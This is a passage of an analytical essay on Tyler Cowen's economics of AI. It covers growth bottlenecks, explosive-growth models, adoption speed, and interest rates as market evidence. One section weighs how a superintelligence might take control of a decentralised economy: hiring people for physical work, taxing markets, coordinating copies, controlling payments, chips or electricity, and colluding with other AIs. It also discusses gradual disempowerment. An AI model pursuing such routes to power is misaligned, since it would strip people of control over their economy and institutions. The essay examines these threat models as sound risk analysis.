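Patel's main reply was that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. Barbers' wages rise because barbers could work elsewhere. If AI can supply a thousand times as many workers to barbershops and restaurants as well as to Google, the shortage goes away. In the two-sector model, *B* then rises along with *A*. Even AI that worked only in sector *A* would raise *B* by freeing people to move there. If each sector began with half the workforce and everyone ended up in *B*, *B* would double and the ceiling on output would rise from 2 to 4.

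Cowen answered that cost disease is only one case of his general point about bottlenecks. He also named energy, regulation, and people themselves, many of whom will fight changes to the world they prepared their children for. He said that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

Mowshowitz responded to the interview point by point in January 2025. He accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, by analogy with the mistaken belief that the amount of work in an economy is fixed. This is partly unfair, since Cowen said that returns to intelligence diminish, not that they stop. Mowshowitz's argument about energy was stronger. He accepted energy as a plausible bottleneck, but pointed out that an economy would have to grow a great deal before it held AI back. He also thought that Cowen's own expectations about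 AI implied more than half a percentage point of growth, and that the forecast made sense only if AI progress stalled. Cowen ruled out that reading in a post the following month, writing that none of his views rested on pessimism about what AI models could do.

Patel also saw a contradiction in Cowen's support for progress studies, a movement that hopes to speed up growth by reforming institutions such as science funders. He asked how such reforms could matter so much if ten billion extra brilliant workers would barely matter. Cowen's answer, that most factors have diminishing returns, is consistent, because in the model reform improves *B* and extra minds improve *A*. His answer about population is less convincing. He was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change growth, yet he agreed that a world with a tenth of today's people could not have today's economy.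 He said that shrinking the population does more harm than growing it does good. But the population reached its present size by growing, so this asymmetry needs more support than he gave it.

Patel's best historical example was China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took power. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 per person, and that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5% a year. Patel answered that people today may look just as poor to their descendants.

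Both have a point. China could copy machines and methods that already worked elsewhere, while a rich country has to wait for someone to invent new ones. But China's people also had to change jobs, move to cities and build power stations, and they did this fast enough for 10% growth. This is evidence that people can adapt faster than Cowen expects, but not that slow experiments or drug trials can be sped up.

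### Output that buys more workers

The case for explosive growth, which Patel put at 20% a year or more, rests on more than a single large addition of workers. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) described a feedback loop. A richer economy can't quickly produce more adults, but it can buy more chips and run more AI workers on them. Those workers raise output, which pays for still more of them.

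Suppose AI and machines can do every task, so that output is *aX*, where *X* is the stock of AI and machines and *a* is what each unit produces in a year. If the economy spends a share *s* of its output on more of them, and nothing wears out, growth is

$$g = sa$$

In a made-up example where a dollar of AI and machines produces 50 cents of output a year and the economy reinvests 30% of its output, growth is 15% a year. The AI workers also do research, and if their ideas raise *a*, the yearly output per dollar, to 70 cents, growth rises to 21%. It keeps rising as long as they keep finding ideas that good.

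Cowen told Patel that Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo had already understood this loop, though in their version population growth supplied the extra workers. They expected scarce land to bring diminishing returns. Cowen granted that they were too pessimistic, but thought people in Silicon Valley had forgotten their logic. The dispute is over the equation's assumption that AI and machines can do *every* task. If some tasks still need people or a fixed supply of land, output no longer keeps pace with *X* and growth slows.

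Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built its 2025 GATE model partly to find out how much such bottlenecks matter. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. The default settings already include bottlenecks, with an implied elasticity of about 0.6. The modellers then added uncertainty among investors, a gap between what AI research is worth to society and to the firms that pay for it, and a rule that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

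GATE is good evidence that cost disease alone does not rule out very fast growth, but much weaker evidence that such growth is coming. It leaves out the slow spread of technology and the robots that manual work would need. Its default settings gave 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and they could not fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) quotes Erdil, who co-wrote GATE, as saying he does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

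### Whether diffusion has to be slow

Since bottlenecks alone don't produce Cowen's growth estimate, it depends heavily on how slowly AI spreads. In December 2025 Patel disputed this part of the argument. He thought people were using slow adoption to excuse what the models still could not do. If AI really were like human workers on a server, he argued, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people, because it could read a company's internal documents in minutes and an employer could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself, whereas each new human hire is a risk.

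Cowen told Hellermark in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring teams to teach businesses how to fit AI into their work, because hardly anyone knew how. He took this as a sign of slow adoption. It also fits Patel's explanation, since firms don't need outside consultants to make a capable new employee useful. If Patel is right, the lag should shrink as models improve, and the history of electricity is a poor guide to how AI will spread. His argument works best for office jobs in competitive firms. Making AI easier to hire does not shorten a drug trial, and a public university can delay adoption for years without going out of business.

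### Forecasts and evidence in 2026

Cowen's forecast is high compared with official forecasts. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put the gain at 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Jones expects larger effects, but later. He notes that desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while their users are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a result from that paper in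 which output is only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that growth reaches 13% by then in the Jones and Tonetti paper's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30%. Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Cowen had cited Jones to Patel as an expert who did not predict very rapid growth, while rejecting Jones's model. Since 30 June 2026 Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the paper.

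Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, come closest to testing Cowen's reasoning, because they share most of it. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Such growth would require, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on the automated goods, and cost disease prevents the latter. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Yet they consider 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline, though they say it is not a forecast. That is four to six times the boost Cowen expects, so a person can reject explosive growth for his reasons and still think his estimate is much too low.

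Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, give three scenarios for American growth in 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. Growth is 2.4% in the modest scenario (close to Cowen's figure), 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. All three use the elasticity of 0.5 from the worked example. They differ mainly in the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by 2030, which is 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one. Even in the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is only 32% higher than it would be without AI, so growth of 15% in one year is compatible with strong bottlenecks if adoption is fast enough.

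Very little of that growth comes from new ideas, because physical tasks still slow down research in the model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside reviewer thought this might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

The latest American productivity figures do not settle whether bottlenecks will keep growth slow. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a good deal. At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial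 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity had been small so far and that the causes of the recent pickup probably predated generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, before the third quarter.

Small effects in 2026 fit Cowen's prediction, but they also fit Anthropic's extreme scenario, since nearly all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Cowen told Hellermark that he would raise his estimate immediately if he saw America's most inefficient institutions rushing to build AI into their work. He thought this was logically possible but highly unlikely.

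## Whether a superintelligence could control a decentralised economy

An AI could take control of an economy even if annual growth rose by only half a percentage point, as Cowen forecasts. Cowen gave his main reasons for doubting that this would happen in the Hayek lecture of June 2023. According to an attendee's notes, he said that AI will lead to more projects, making an economy more complex and harder to plan centrally, that decentralised systems are hard to take over, and that AI can't work in physical space. He compared how people and AI might live together to the relationship between humans and dogs, which evolved alongside each other.

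Seven months later Cowen told Patel that people who fear AI imagine "the little people" facing a big monster that keeps getting bigger. He starts instead from a decentralized world of competing powers. He said his view might in some ways be the more pessimistic one, because nobody in such a world can simply legislate safety. He might think differently if he believed countries could cooperate on AI, or that only one could make progress on it.

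Cowen expected AI agents to build markets that would be part of this world. The agents might pay each other in Bitcoin at first and in their own currencies later, with property rights based on something like NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. Their economy would start as a tiny share of GDP and then grow. Cowen recalled that Don Lavoie led research on such markets at George Mason in the 1980s and that Hayek found the subject interesting. Cowen saw no reason to keep this economy separate from the human one. A person who needed a proofreader would tell an AI assistant to hire another AI and pay it.

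This forecast weakens the point about physical space. If people can hire AIs, then an AI with money can also hire people to do physical work, such as building a warehouse.

### From dispersed knowledge to dispersed power

Cowen has never spelled out how Hayek's point about knowledge leads to a conclusion about takeovers. The argument would have to be roughly that no mind can hold all the knowledge an economy uses, so none can allocate resources as well as a market does, and therefore none can dominate the economy.

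Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's work on centralized control casts doubt on the first step, at least for knowledge that AI can collect. Even if the first two steps hold, the third doesn't follow, because a ruler can dominate an economy while running it badly.

Cowen told Patel that factory managers in the later Soviet Union set prices too low so that they could take bribes, and that true central planning had lasted only a few years. Yet he said that a highly centralized Communist Party stood behind this decentralized system. The party never solved Hayek's problem, but it ruled for about seventy years because it controlled the army, the police and appointments to important jobs.

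A ruler can also leave markets running and tax them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an economy produces 100 under markets and 60 under a central plan, and that its people need 40 to live. A planner then has at most 20 left for other purposes. A ruler who takes 30% of what the markets produce gets 30, and the people keep 70. So if Hayek is right about planning, a superintelligence that wanted resources would have a good reason to keep the markets running.

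A superintelligence might not even need to tax the participants in a decentralised economy to control it. The billions of copies that Patel described could each learn about one part of the economy and trade at market prices, while all pursuing the same goal. Hayek's argument explains why knowledge would stay scattered among the copies, but he did not have to consider traders who all want the same thing, because people never do.

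Decentralized systems also tend to have a few points that everyone depends on. Cowen himself made this argument to Patel in a discussion of anarchy. He worries about clearing houses and payment networks because their members can collude and cut off anyone who refuses to cooperate. He agreed that even cryptocurrency exchanges had become quite centralized, though he expected new assets to keep appearing and centralization to come in waves. An AI that controlled payments, chips or electricity could put pressure on a firm without knowing anything about how the firm works.

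Cowen thinks relative safety has historically come from dominant powers, and he hopes the United States and some of its allies will dominate AI. If a country can dominate a decentralized world, he needs a further reason to think an AI could not.

### What a Hayekian can answer

A Hayekian can reply that a ruler who depends on markets must leave other people with property and some freedom in how they use it, which limits what the ruler can do. The Soviet party could not easily stop its managers from taking bribes, because the managers knew things about their factories that the party didn't. If an AI seized a company, the employees who understood its customers could leave or keep quiet. The AI would also have rivals among governments, firms and other AIs. Each would have knowledge the AI lacked, and they would respond to its moves in ways it could not foresee.

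This answer is better than the three-step argument because it doesn't depend on efficiency. Rival AIs make a sudden takeover by one system less likely, provided that they are about as capable as that system and do not join it. They give much less protection if one system is far ahead, or if the AIs find it easier to bargain with each other than with people.

Cowen also expects human institutions to hinder an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of extinction from AI, had worried that an AI could read the whole legal code and threaten people with penalties. Cowen told Patel that people wouldn't be afraid, because the courts are so slow that they would wait 70 or 700 years for a hearing. But the same slowness would delay anyone who sued to stop an AI.

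The Hayekian answer also assumes that whoever runs the economy will keep needing what people know. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) question that assumption, arguing that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Firms now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence over both. Once AI does people's work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. These losses of influence can reinforce each other, for example when companies use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

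This is a difficult case for Cowen because it requires no big monster and fits everything he predicts about AI agents' markets. Prices direct resources to whoever can pay. If AI companies and their agents do most of the spending, land and electricity will go to data centres through the same process that rationed tin in Hayek's example. People who own shares or land might still do well, and voters could tax the AI companies while they still have the power to. If people remain involved in most of the economy for another 20 or 30 years, as Cowen expects, they will also have time to act. But competition among AIs would not solve the problem for them and might make it worse.

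### Whether anyone can predict a takeover

Cowen's best-known argument against worrying about extinction uses Hayek differently. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology. Nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would bring, good or bad. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. The article is The Free Press's reprint of his March post "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history".

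Cowen also thought that arguing about the subject makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easy to describe but nobody can describe in advance how a complicated new society will hold together. At some point, he wrote, a person's "inner Hayekian" should take over. The phrase refers to Hayek's humility about complex systems and has little to do with his argument that knowledge is dispersed among many people. Cowen still supported AI safety work and had funded some of it. He wanted development to go ahead because he thought the stable period Americans were used to was ending anyway, and because he preferred American AI to Chinese AI.

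Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "nobody knows" to "it will be fine". In Alexander's analogy, astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody can predict what will happen, but that is no reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, one of which is killing everyone, would not make the danger 1%, because the items need not be equally likely. History doesn't settle the question either, because although no major invention has killed humanity, Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one.

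Alexander is right that uncertainty does not make a danger improbable. He is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Dividing the future into "people survive" and "people die out" gives extinction a probability of 50%, but dividing survival into nine futures lowers it to 10%. He found the same problem in Cowen's argument. Alexander's own estimate of 33% for extinction rests on other reasoning.

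Mowshowitz replied that he would accept Cowen's reasoning for ordinary tools, and even for GPT-4, but he denied that extinction depends on one specific scenario. In his view, systems that are smarter and faster than people, can copy themselves and pursue goals will end up in control by one route or another, and most of the futures they might bring about would not include people. Similarly, someone might reasonably have predicted that humans would use fire to dominate other animals, even though nobody could have foreseen the details of what it would lead to.

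Mowshowitz's reply is consistent with Hayek's own views. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that people can often predict the general pattern a complex system will follow, even when they can't predict particular events. But Mowshowitz assumes that greater intelligence brings control, which Cowen doubts. Mowshowitz's reply therefore shows that unpredictability doesn't settle the dispute, which still depends on whether a decentralized economy can resist a superintelligence's control.

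Cowen does not always remain agnostic, and he has made a forecast that people can argue about with evidence. He told Patel that the risk of everyone dying was quite low, but that there was a high risk, with or without AI, of collapse into something like the medieval Balkans, with far fewer people. He thought more intelligence would probably help against all these dangers.

### Where the fear would show up in prices

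Cowen likes to ask people with a large fear where it would show up in asset prices. The question is Hayekian because prices combine what many separate people know. But when Patel asked it about Cowen's own fear that destroying a city might one day cost only $50,000, Cowen said that an index of share-price volatility would rise at some point, "probably not soon". So Cowen takes seriously a danger that he doesn't expect to show up in prices soon, and people who fear AI can give the same answer.

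The question also fits badly with his 2023 post. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, as the post argues, investors have no knowledge of it that prices could combine. Prices may still show whether investors are worried, but Cowen told Patel that rational market forecasts are often wrong.

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen answered the writer Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw a real chance that it would kill everyone. Chivers thought betting against shares would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen suggested keeping most savings in shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if share prices fall a long way. He argued that most disasters would cause alarm, and the puts would pay off, before anyone died. Few people who worry about AI buy these puts,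 and he suspects this is because they don't really expect such a bad outcome.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI safety do give investment advice, and that most of it is bullish. They had told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend call options that pay out if the whole market rises sharply. They believe AI will transform the economy and might kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. Yglesias admitted it was a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI.

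Cowen gives little weight to such trades, because someone who holds shares can earn a normal return while being wrong about AI. That is fair, but puts are also a narrow test, because they suit someone who expects a visible slide towards disaster while the markets are still open. In a sudden takeover nobody would have time to collect, and a gradual one might come with record profits and rising share prices. A trade can also go wrong for someone who is right about AI. An AI-focused hedge fund, Situational Awareness, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026, and Cowen did not see this as particularly worrying for AI's progress.

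### Real interest rates since 2022

Long-term real interest rates, which exclude inflation, should be a better test than shares, because either explosive growth or a risk of extinction ought to raise them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in 2023. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. The standard formula is

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

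Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), *g* is expected growth, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. The American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that transformative AI was probably not coming within 30 to 50 years, or that investors were badly wrong.

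The test is less sensitive to extinction than these figures suggest. Suppose investors saw a one-in-three chance of extinction within 30 years, which is Alexander's probability with a date added. A 30-year bond would be worth a third less to them, and its yearly return would have to rise by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{3}}\right)^{1/30} - 1 \approx 1.4\%$$

Real rates have since risen by about that much. The 30-year rate had passed 3% by August 2026, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. The 10-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. But the formula also gives 3% for ordinary growth of 2% and no transformative AI. It was already too high by 1.4 points in 2022, so an investor can learn little from the level of rates and has to ask why they moved.

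Much of the rise is recent. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing in March 2026 why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that the increase in 10-year yields since late February was mostly in real rates rather than expected inflation.

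Analysts disagree about why long-term yields have risen. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, pointed to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if lenders expect no great change in growth. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, overwhelmingly blamed the American budget deficit. Strategists at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly through expected growth, as reported in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Applying that share to the whole 1.4-point rise since 2022 gives about 0.3 points, which in the formula means about 0.3 points of extra growth a year. Extending ING's estimate this way is a stretch, but the result is much closer to Cowen's forecast than to explosive growth.

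Cowen predicted in a newspaper column that AI would push real interest rates up for a long time, and so far they have risen. He also told Patel his "third law", that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong.

The best attempt to isolate AI's effect is Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which studies American government bonds around major model releases, 30 of them in the July 2026 version. Surprisingly, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved as they did around other dates.

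Marginal Revolution's post on an earlier version (2025) answered the question in the title with "No", because in the simplest model falling yields mean lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi conclude almost the reverse. They think investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves bonds with no direct connection to AI. They also find the simplest interpretation hard to believe, since it implies that an average release cut expected annual growth by 0.05 points. Kung and Paron also question it in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Their research suggests that good news about AI makes government debt safer by improving the public finances.

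Caleb Maresca offers another explanation in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero, so an investor who watched only government bonds would see no sign of the boom. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may lose income as AI replaces their work. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar outcome.
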